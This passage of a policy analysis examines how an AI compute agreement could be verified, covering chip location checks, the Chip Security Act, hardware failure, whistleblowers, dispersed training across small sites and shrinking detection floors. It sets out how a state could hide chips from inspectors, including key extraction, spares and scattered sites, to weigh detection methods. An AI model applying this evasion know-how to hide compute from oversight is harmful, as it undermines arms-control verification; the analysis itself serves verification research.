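A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a private key (a secret code unique to that chip) and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light,

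greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × speed of light.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip can't be in China. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometers.

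A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern China, or it could be in Malaysia on a bad connection. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so network problems can cause false alarms but can't help a smuggled chip pass the location check.

Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could have another device answer from an approved location while the real chip was elsewhere. They think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before this method can withstand a determined state.

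The method is also limited for finding hidden clusters because it gives only a chip's rough area. That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has stayed out of China, but not to distinguish a declared building in China from a secret one nearby, so inspectors would still have to match serial numbers to buildings. A hidden chip also doesn't have to respond, and a lack of response could mean that it has broken, been switched off or been moved to a covert project.

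Existing chips are a problem too, unless someone adds a secure processor to each one. If every new chip had the feature and the world's total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, 85% of it would come from chips with the feature after two years. But the older chips would still exist, and today's stock of 50 million H100-equivalents is far more than any covert effort needs.

### The Chip Security Act

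No law required location verification as of early December 2026. The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Congress is considering it as part of the annual defense bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

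The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could use timed signals, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement instead, and that the text doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner could then move chips before the inspectors came.

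The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the tracking feature could give attackers a new way in. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or anything else that would limit how a chip works.

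Even if the act passes, it would be only a partial model for an arms control agreement. It covers chips that leave the United States, so China couldn't use it to check the far larger number that stay there.

### How long hidden chips last

A hidden cluster that receives no new chips shrinks as its hardware fails, but how fast is uncertain. Roughly half of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run involved a fault in a chip or its memory. That is about 200 faults among 16,384 H100s in 54 days, equivalent to 8% of the chips a year. The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because a restart or repair fixes many faults. But those chips were new, and nobody has published good data on how H100s fail after ten years of heavy use.

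Companies commonly write off AI servers over about five or six years, which may be one source of the belief that chips last only that long. Microsoft, however, rented out Nvidia's K80 chips from 2016 to 2023. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but that matters less to a covert project that can't buy replacements.

The next table applies different chip failure rates to the covert project in *AI 2040*, which starts with 500,000 H100-equivalents and would take 14 years if no chips failed. It uses the earlier rule with *a* = 0.5, so losing half the chips slows research by about 30%.

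| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 14 years | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| 8% | 66% | 31% | 21 |
| 13% | 50% | 14% | More than 50 |

At a failure rate of 14% a year, the project would run out of chips before finishing the research. A slow project is therefore very sensitive to failure rates within the disputed range, but a short one is not. At 8% a year, a cluster still has 78% of its chips after three years and works at 88% of its original speed.

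A state could avoid the slowdown by hiding spares from the start, but these would add to the number of chips missing from the balance. At a failure rate of 8% a year, keeping 10,000 chips running for ten years takes about 8,000 spares. Keeping the *AI 2040* project at full strength for 14 years takes about 560,000 spares, so the project would have to divert more than twice as many chips before the agreement began as it would without spares.

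## Human sources, intercepted communications and the combined chance of detection

A satellite image can show a building with large chillers, and a chip balance can show that 50,000 chips are missing. Connecting the two usually takes someone who knows what is inside the building. Most draft schemes therefore include human sources. Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence among the methods that need little or no access to the suspected state. Scher and colleagues propose that states share their intelligence findings with the agreement's technical body, which could then inspect suspicious sites.

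### What people, payments and messages can reveal

A whistleblower is an insider who reports a project, and a defector is one who also leaves the country. Either may know where the project is, what it is for and who else works on it. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public whistleblower programs, so that staff could report violations without revealing other secrets.

Existing laws and bills mostly deal with companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, before Congress since May 2025, would strengthen protections for people who report security flaws, illegal conduct or dangers to the public, according to IFP. Such a law can stop an employer from firing someone, but a person who exposes a secret government project may face prison or worse, and would probably need a safe way to leave the country with their family.

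Inspectors can also interview researchers separately and check their accounts for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them. Without such tools, interviews work only if some of the people involved lie badly. In Iraq before the 2003 invasion, many scientists refused to meet UN inspectors without an Iraqi official in the room.

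Researchers' careers can reveal a secret project even if nobody talks. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it. Today, well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing and had no visible employer might attract similar attention. This clue is weak now because AI companies publish so little. It would be stronger under Plan A, because the "total research transparency" that the AI Futures Project wants would make silence unusual.

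Payments and company records help most when the chips come from abroad. Kondi used corporate data to map the owners behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. The chips for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $3 billion, so buying them abroad could leave similar records. Domestic purchases are much harder to follow, and $3 billion is only about 1% of China's official defense budget.

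Intercepted communications can reveal a cluster even if it exchanges little data with the outside, because the people who build, supply and manage it have to talk to each other. An intercepted call about a delayed electrical transformer, for example, might be enough to identify one building among thousands. IFP recommends that American agencies target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers and chip companies, along with the laboratories' computer systems and the firms that service them.

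*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but produce so much noise and disinformation that human sources will matter more. It also notes that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. That would make human sources harder to reach.

### Two secret nuclear programs

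Iraq began a secret program in the early 1980s to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets called calutrons. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's declared nuclear site but didn't notice the program. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed one of the main calutron plants without knowing what it was.

After the war, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the program. American satellites photographed crews moving large metal discs, and inspectors pursued them. On 28 June 1991 the inspectors photographed calutron parts on trucks leaving a military base near Fallujah, while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the program the following month, about nine years after it began. The satellite images made sense only after the engineer explained what to look for, and his account might not have convinced anyone without the photographs.

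In Syria, the technical evidence came first. Syria began building a nuclear reactor near Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, around 2001. By 2006 American analysts had found the building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was, because Syria had hidden the cooling and power equipment that usually identifies a reactor. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor that September, about six years after construction started.

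If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the average wait is one divided by that chance. Waits of six and nine years would then correspond to chances of about 17% and 11% a year. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the estimate is probably biased upward because it can't include programs that were never found. On the other hand, neither country had an agreement under which foreign states were searching for hidden sites.

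Human sources can also mislead. Intelligence services missed a real Iraqi program in the 1980s, but about twenty years later they believed an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist. The United States used his claims to argue for the 2003 invasion.

American officials and journalists alleged that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, were using Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, but they published no technical proof. Recent technical evidence supports their claims. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported numerical patterns matching Blackwell hardware in six Chinese models released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies match an older generation of Nvidia chips. The investigators reproduced the match on real Blackwell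 chips for two of the six models. The patterns show which hardware created the models' initial values, and it is likely, but not certain, that the same hardware trained them.

### How automation affects leaks

People are the most likely source of leaks in any secret project, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, which notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. A covert AI effort might need far fewer, since *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers.

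If each of *n* people has the same small chance *q* of exposing the project in a year, and they act independently, then

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Nobody has good data on *q*, but past projects give a rough idea of its size. Iraq's nuclear program had at least 7,000 workers by the end. If it averaged half that many over nine years, it used about 30,000 person-years of work before the engineer's defection exposed the calutrons. According to Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*, China's effort to build its own advanced chipmaking machines has involved thousands of engineers over six years, and people involved have described it to the press. That effort has probably also used tens of thousands of person-years. The examples below therefore set *q* at 1 in 30,000, though it could easily be several times higher or lower.

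The next table applies this to a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The staff numbers are assumptions.

| | Human researchers | Research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Data center technicians | 200 | 200 |
| Builders and suppliers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 3,200 | 2,300 |
| Yearly chance of a leak, if everyone is equally likely to expose the project | 10% | 7% |
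| Yearly chance, if builders and suppliers are a tenth as likely | 5% | 2% |

Replacing 90% of the researchers removes only 28% of the people involved, because the project still needs workers to pour concrete, deliver transformers and replace broken parts. But a builder may know only that the government wanted a building with a lot of electricity. If such workers are much less likely than researchers to expose the project, automation would reduce the chance of a leak over five years from 21% to 8%.

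A builder's knowledge might be useless to inspectors on its own. But if satellite images had already narrowed the search to twenty buildings, one electrician who remembered installing cables for rows of servers could be enough to identify the right one. Automation therefore makes human sources more dependent on the other methods.

A state can also choose a small team more carefully than a large one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research, according to IFP. People with such views are the most likely to report a violation, and a government could keep them out of a team of 100 more easily than a team of 1,000.

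Small teams and AI agents could also make detection easier. Each member of a small team probably knows more about the project, so one defector could expose all of it. Agents also record most of what they do, so a foreign intelligence service that broke into their computers might learn more than it could from a laboratory where people discuss ideas in person.

### Combining several methods

Suppose that satellite images have a 30% chance of revealing a hidden cluster, electricity data 40% and human sources 50%. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

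1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 79%.

The three methods together are much more likely to find a covert project than the best one alone, but the gain is smaller if they tend to fail on the same projects. Suppose 40% of covert projects are so well hidden that none of the methods can find them. To keep the same overall success rates, the methods would need to find 50%, 67% and 83% of the rest. Together they would then find 97% of these, but only 58% of all projects. In the worst case, satellites and electricity data find only clusters that human sources would have found anyway, and the combined chance stays at 50%.

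The combined chance can also be higher than 79% if hiding from one method makes a project more visible to another. Putting a cluster inside a mountain hides the chips from satellites, but it takes more builders, and each of them might talk. A verifier should therefore fund methods that fail for different reasons, even if each is mediocre on its own.

### How the chance grows over the years

A constant yearly chance *p* accumulates in the same way:

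chance of detection within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 51% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 96% |

Slow projects are therefore much riskier for a cheating state than the yearly figures suggest. But missed detections in different years can be correlated, just as they can across methods. If half of all projects face a 40% chance of detection each year and the other half face none, the average in the first year is still 20%. After five years, inspectors would have found only 46% of the projects, compared with 67% if every project faced a 20% chance each year, and nearly all the remaining projects would be ones they can't find. The yearly chance probably also falls once construction ends and a project stops hiring and buying equipment.

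The same arithmetic shows how much reassurance a verifier should take from finding nothing. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a rival has a covert project, and would find such a project with a chance of 20% a year. After five years without a discovery, Bayes' rule gives

(0.3 × 0.33) ÷ (0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7) ≈ 12%.

If the rival's project could be one of the undetectable half, the answer is 19%. Evidence that a project exists can change the estimate much faster. A defector's story that is ten times as likely to reach the verifier if a project exists as if none does would raise an estimate of 12% to about 58%. But if a rival intelligence service or an ambitious exile might have invented the story, it could be only twice as likely, and the estimate would rise to 21%.

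### The covert-project estimate in Plan A

Plan A's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing leaves out the chance that the United States would find the project later. The estimate also includes projects for which the United States has any evidence short of unambiguous proof. The United States could therefore strongly suspect some of these projects from the start, and would have to decide whether suspicion was enough to act on.

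According to the scenario, the United States would very likely detect even the smaller project in the branch, with 500,000 H100-equivalents. If "very likely" means 90% and the project runs from 2030 to 2044, the yearly chance of detection must be about 15%, which is within the range implied by the two nuclear cases. The median project of 1.5 million H100-equivalents might finish in eight years, so a 90% chance of catching it in time would require 25% a year. A project three times as large should be easier to find, but nobody has shown that its size would raise the yearly chance that much.

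Plan A depends on the covert project being both slow and detectable. Stolen weights would speed the project up and leave less time to find it. In the earlier example, a project that stole a declared model in 2035 could finish in 2036. With a 15% chance of detection each year, the chance of finding it by then is 62%, compared with 90% for a project that runs until 2044.

Ten years without a discovery would not by itself justify the confidence expected in the scenario by 2040. If the chance of detection were 15% a year, a verifier who initially saw a 30% chance of a covert project would still see an 8% chance after those ten years. The remaining confidence would have to come from the scenario's better lie detectors and verification tools. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) treats covert projects as one of the areas that most need research. He thinks it should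 be quite possible to improve the analysis a lot and to find more ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

### Six layers, three of them about people

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Shows the most about what chips are doing | Unsolved technical problems, and some existing chips may need replacing |
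| Devices that intercept data between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure things like power use | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
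| Interviews | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to do it alone | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements because these are less robust. They expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until much more research and development is done. They think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

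Nobody can attach a sensor to a hidden cluster before finding it, so the hardware layers help mostly indirectly, by confirming that known chips are where they should be and are doing what their owners say. Much of the detection therefore depends on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and the recruitment of spies. These layers may be less independent than they look, because they can all fail if the team is small and loyal. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, their combined chance would be 66% if they were independent, but might stay close to 30% if they all depended on the same few people. Intercepted communications and stolen computer files, which Baker and colleagues count under national intelligence, are a better backup because they can work even if nobody inside the project wants to talk.

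IFP similarly expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the work of certifying compliance if companies or governments want a deal before verification hardware is ready. That may happen because, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It recommends that American agencies start finding out now where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing and how they use it, much as they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. IFP would combine human sources and intercepted communications with satellite and infrared images and chip accounting, giving imagery a larger role than Baker and colleagues do.

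IFP also wants the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI to put their work on Chinese technology in one place, under one leadership and on shared computer systems. Analysts would see all the raw material from human sources and intercepts and could hire outside AI specialists to help interpret it. This should help with the problem American analysts had in Syria, where an image of a building meant little until someone compared it with evidence from inside. But a spy with that access could reveal many sources at once.

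An agency that finds a hidden cluster may struggle to prove to other governments that it exists without exposing its source. The United States published its evidence on the Syrian reactor in April 2008, seven months after Israel had destroyed the building. The IAEA concluded only in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

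## Spreading the work over many small sites

A state could divide its hidden chips among many small sites instead of putting them in one building. Each site would be harder to find, but there would be more of them for inspectors to discover, and some of the work would suffer from being divided.

### Which work divides well

The work of running AI agents can be split almost perfectly across many sites, because separate copies of a model mostly send each other text and code. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A model that could automate AI research might therefore drive rapid progress through inference alone.

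Groups of agents have already cooperated through shared records of their work. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents spend nearly 12 days building a language model out of parts of existing ones, without training it. The agents had no manager or shared conversation, and coordinated by publishing 1,703 results, ideas and checks to a common record. The best method built on a chain of 145 contributions. Eight of the agents ran on one machine, so the experiment didn't test whether agents can cooperate across distant sites, but a record of text and code can be copied anywhere. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program in a shared codebase.

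Small experiments are also easy to divide among sites. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents trained models separately, each within a limit on computing, and posted their results to a shared forum. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents an eight-chip server each and asked them to turn a raw model into a useful assistant. After 104 hours and about $12,000, the agents' model scored 67.3 on a set of six tests, compared with 66.5 for the developer's finished version. These agents exchanged trained models as well as text, and every new best result after the first 21 hours combined the training of several agents. Their model had only 4 billion parameters and took up about 8 gigabytes. The largest models are more than a hundred times that size, so sites would take much longer to exchange them.

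Reinforcement learning is harder to divide. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights. Distant sites can produce the attempts, but they must regularly receive the adjusted weights. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters this way across up to four regions and came within 9% of the speed of a single data center. They also cite the software company Cursor, which trained a model of about 1 trillion parameters using chips in three regions.

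Spreading the work over many small sites hurts large training runs the most. Companies already train models across several data centers (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025), but those sites are large, and the companies can afford fast connections between them. Over slow connections, each site has to train its own copy of the model for a while before combining it with the others, and the copies diverge. According to *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026), using more copies for the same amount of training produces a steadily worse model, though newer training methods reduce this effect. In a *LACCO* (2026) test of a standard method on a very small model, going from 2 copies to 16 raised prediction error by 7%.

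Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) equates dividing a training run among eight sites with a 1.5-fold cut in compute. If the pattern continued, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much compute as one site to train an equally good model, and 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled training runs spread over many sites and found that they could exceed the limits in proposed agreements, though at a higher cost than on a single cluster. The analysis extrapolates well beyond published experiments, to AI models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures for the largest runs very uncertain.

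The dispute over how much agents depend on large experiments therefore affects both how many chips a covert effort needs and how widely it can scatter them. If small experiments are enough, the effort needs few chips and can scatter nearly all of them. If agents need experiments close to the size of frontier models, it needs far more chips and has to keep many of them together or accept the losses from scattering them.

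### What dispersion costs the violator

Spreading the work over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips a state has to obtain. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new training methods change how developers can use compute, but not how much they need. A project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would leave the same gap in the chip balance whether it used one building or 100. If it also wanted to train large models at the same pace, it would need about 25,000, which would make the gap larger.

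The state would also need 100 buildings, each with 100 chips and its own power connection, cooling and deliveries. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, 10,000 chips would have about five interruptions a day. In one building, a technician can walk to the broken server, but with 100 sites, someone would often have to travel to repair it. Teague and colleagues concluded that maintenance might make an underwater cluster clearly detectable even after construction. But visits to ordinary buildings attract much less attention, and a project that mostly runs agents can leave some broken chips unrepaired.

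More sites usually mean more people. The earlier staff estimates for a cluster of 100,000 chips, scaled down to a single site with 10,000, give about 220 technicians, builders and suppliers. If the chips were instead spread over 100 small sites with 20 people each, the total would be 2,000. If each person has a 1 in 30,000 chance of exposing the project in a year, as guessed earlier, the yearly chance of a leak from these workers would rise from 0.7% to 6%. A traveling repair crew would keep the number of people down, but each member could expose many sites.

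Koopmanschap and Barten emphasize instead that smaller facilities employ fewer people, attract less public notice and leave fewer traces. If each site involved only five people, the chance of a leak would be less than 2% a year. Those people might also know too little to recognize what they were working on.

### The chance of finding at least one site

The earlier formula for leaks also works for sites, if inspectors are equally likely to find each one and the discoveries are independent. If each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of being found in a given year, the chance that inspectors find at least one that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Over five years, it is more than 99%.

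| Yearly chance for each site | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |

The result depends heavily on the chance of finding each site, and 1% may be too high. Leaks from the 20 people at a site would contribute less than 0.07% a year, by the estimate above. Satellite images would contribute almost nothing for sites this small, so most of the 1% would have to come from electricity records, chip records or inspections.

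Suppose a single building with all 10,000 chips has a 15% chance of being detected each year, the rate implied by *AI 2040*'s claim that the United States would very likely find the covert project. Dividing the chips among 100 sites lowers the chance that at least one site is found only if each site's chance is below about 0.16%, more than 90 times lower than the single building's. A site's chance might well be higher than that if inspectors can see electricity records, but dispersion could plausibly make the project safer from detection if the government controls the records and hides them.

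The chances of finding different sites may also not be independent, because a state is likely to build its sites in similar ways. Suppose there is a 50% chance that inspectors know how to recognize such sites. If they do, they have a 2% chance of finding each one per year, and if they don't, they have no chance. The average yearly chance for each site is still 1%, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 63% to 43%.

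### Whether one find would expose the rest

If finding one site exposed the whole network, the state in the 1% example would have a 63% chance of losing everything in the first year. If finding a site exposed no others, the state would lose about one site a year, or 1% of its chips. That is less than the 2% a year it would lose to breakdowns even at the lowest failure rate considered earlier, and the research would hardly slow down.

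Finding one site would probably expose the others in some cases but not all. MIRI expects that an inspection could turn up evidence linking one site to the rest. Sites might share technicians, suppliers or a source of money, and inspectors could trace the chips' serial numbers to a common purchase. If each find had a 20% chance of leading inspectors to the other sites, the chance of losing the network would be 18% in the first year and 63% over five years.

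The shared record that agents use to cooperate could also help inspectors. A record like the one Zhang and colleagues used contains the history of the whole project, including which agent contributed what. A copy found at one site could prove that a large research effort existed, even if it didn't show where the other sites were. The state would then find it harder to blame the site on a careless company.

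Inspectors who find one site also have to decide whether to inspect it immediately or look for others first. With some methods, training can continue after a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time rather than one by one. But waiting to find more sites gives the project longer to run and the state more time to notice that inspectors are watching.

### Countermeasures that target chips and people

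Rahman rates six countermeasures and judges three of them less effective against states than against private groups:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against a state | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
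| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgment, not the result of tests, and they concern large training runs. The measures that depend on data connections would probably work less well for research agents, because agents have less data to send.

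A chip registry is the strongest of these measures because it works however the missing chips are arranged. Its main gap is still the existing stock, because a state can combine old, unregistered chips with newer ones in the same training run. The memory limit in MIRI's draft complements a registry by forcing a violator to use more sites.

Whistleblower programs should become more effective as a project involves more people. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from their report of a financial violation. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would apply this model to illegal chip exports. MIRI argues that a state with tens of thousands of sites could never be sure that all its technicians would stay silent.

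Even so, Rahman rates the effectiveness of these programs against a state as low, mainly because a program run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. The rewards also depend on collecting a fine, which a government caught cheating might refuse to pay, so the other parties would probably have to fund the rewards themselves.

### How many inspections would be enough

In a challenge inspection, one party demands to see a particular site at short notice. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out under the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed each side 18 a year. But those inspections covered bases the two countries had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in its first 25 years.

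Inspections depend on leads from other methods, because eighteen a year would achieve very little if inspectors chose buildings at random. The United States has about 490,000 commercial buildings that draw at least 50 kilowatts on average. If 100 of them were hidden sites, 18 random visits would have a 0.4% chance of finding one. If electricity records narrowed the list to the 100 hidden sites and the estimated 3,700 ordinary buildings with similarly steady loads, the same 18 visits would have a 38% chance. The estimate of 3,700 is probably too low, and with ten times as many ordinary buildings on the list, the chance would fall to about 5%.

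More inspections would help, but states may not agree to them. In the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not technical analysis. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

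Staffing could also limit inspections. AMC Insights (2026) reports that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap is a bigger problem for checking what declared chips are doing than for finding hidden ones, because an inspector can recognize a room full of servers without being an AI researcher but may need to be one to work out what the servers were used for.

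### Why watching the network does less

Limiting internet speeds would slow dispersed training, but Rahman considers it impractical. Any cap low enough to slow training would also affect ordinary households and businesses, and a government could exempt its own covert project. A cap would hardly affect agents that exchange text and code.

Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for data transfers that indicate dispersed training, but warns that capable adversaries might evade this monitoring. Rahman is more pessimistic. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a monitor can see how much data goes where but not what it contains, and many innocent activities move similar amounts. A foreign verifier would also need data from providers that the cheating state can control.

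*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over the whole computing infrastructure. The paper also warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if dispersed training keeps improving.

By late 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models, according to Epoch AI. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen in the 2020s, because small companies and volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. A state could buy the chips or divert them from its own data centers, so the main obstacle for a covert state project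 would be getting that many chips past the registry.

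## When a useful effort becomes too small to find

Satellite images, electricity records and leaks all reveal less as a hidden cluster shrinks. If better algorithms also let smaller clusters do dangerous work, a dangerous covert effort will eventually be too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point."

### Where the floor is now

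By one estimate, searchers can find most sites larger than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them, but finding smaller ones is much harder. If a state does hide its site, a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected.

The lower figure comes from a single open study, Clymer's satellite classifier, which can't rule out that smaller sites are detectable too. The upper figure, 100,000, is mostly a judgment, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of concealment is very uncertain. It may still be the more relevant figure, because a cheating state would presumably try to hide its site. Neither figure is a strict limit, because a defector can expose a site of any size.

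Some of the covert efforts estimated earlier are below these sizes. If agents learn enough from small experiments, 6,000 to 26,000 H100-equivalents could be enough to work at half the pace of a large laboratory that doesn't use agents. If they need large experiments, even a tenth of that pace takes about 81,000, which searchers would probably notice unless the state hid the site well. The covert project in *AI 2040* has 500,000, which is above both figures if it is all in one place.

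### The crossing time

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes *F* H100-equivalents to reach, the smallest site that inspectors reliably find has *D*, and the required computing falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the effort needs *F* ÷ *r*^*t*. Setting that equal to *D* gives the time until it drops below the floor:

*t* = ln(*F* ÷ *D*) ÷ ln(*r*).

| H100-equivalents needed now | Detection floor | Years if *r* = 1.5 | Years if *r* = 3 | Years if *r* = 10 |
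|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The date when a useful effort becomes too small to find depends more on how fast its chip requirement falls each year than on how many chips it needs at the start. If the detection floor is 10,000 chips and the requirement falls threefold a year, an effort that starts out needing five times as many chips drops below the floor only a year and a half later. If the requirement falls 1.5-fold a year instead, even the smaller effort drops below the floor 3.6 years later than it would at the threefold rate.

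The formula works for the absolute test but not the relative one, because a rival with the same improved algorithms also speeds up. It also assumes that all the chips are at one site, but a state could split 100,000 chips evenly among ten sites and immediately have only 10,000 at each.

### How fast the required computing falls

Most published estimates measure how much less computing it takes each year to train a model of a given quality. The usual figure is a threefold reduction, from a 2024 study. Scher and Thiergart illustrate it with a model that would have needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 but about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about three- and fourfold, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

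Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and tracks how much computing each level takes. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models that reached a given level with less computing than any earlier model, and finds that the computing required halves every two months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this work and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

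| Source | Yearly fall | Years from 100,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for large training runs | 2.2-fold | 2.9 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 3-fold | 2.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| MIRI, headline figure | 60-fold | 0.6 |

The highest estimate, from MIRI, is the least secure. According to Epoch AI, MIRI's analysis gave a median of 16-fold and an overall guess of 20-fold. All these estimates depend on small sets of models, and comparing just two models can give an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be a factor of more than 200 million.

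Computing requirements may also fall more slowly for a hidden project than they did for these models. Some of the savings come from distillation, which trains a small model to copy a larger one that somebody has to build first. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied for 3% of the computing. A state can therefore expect computing requirements to fall quickly for matching what declared companies have already done, and more slowly for reaching a capability that nobody has.

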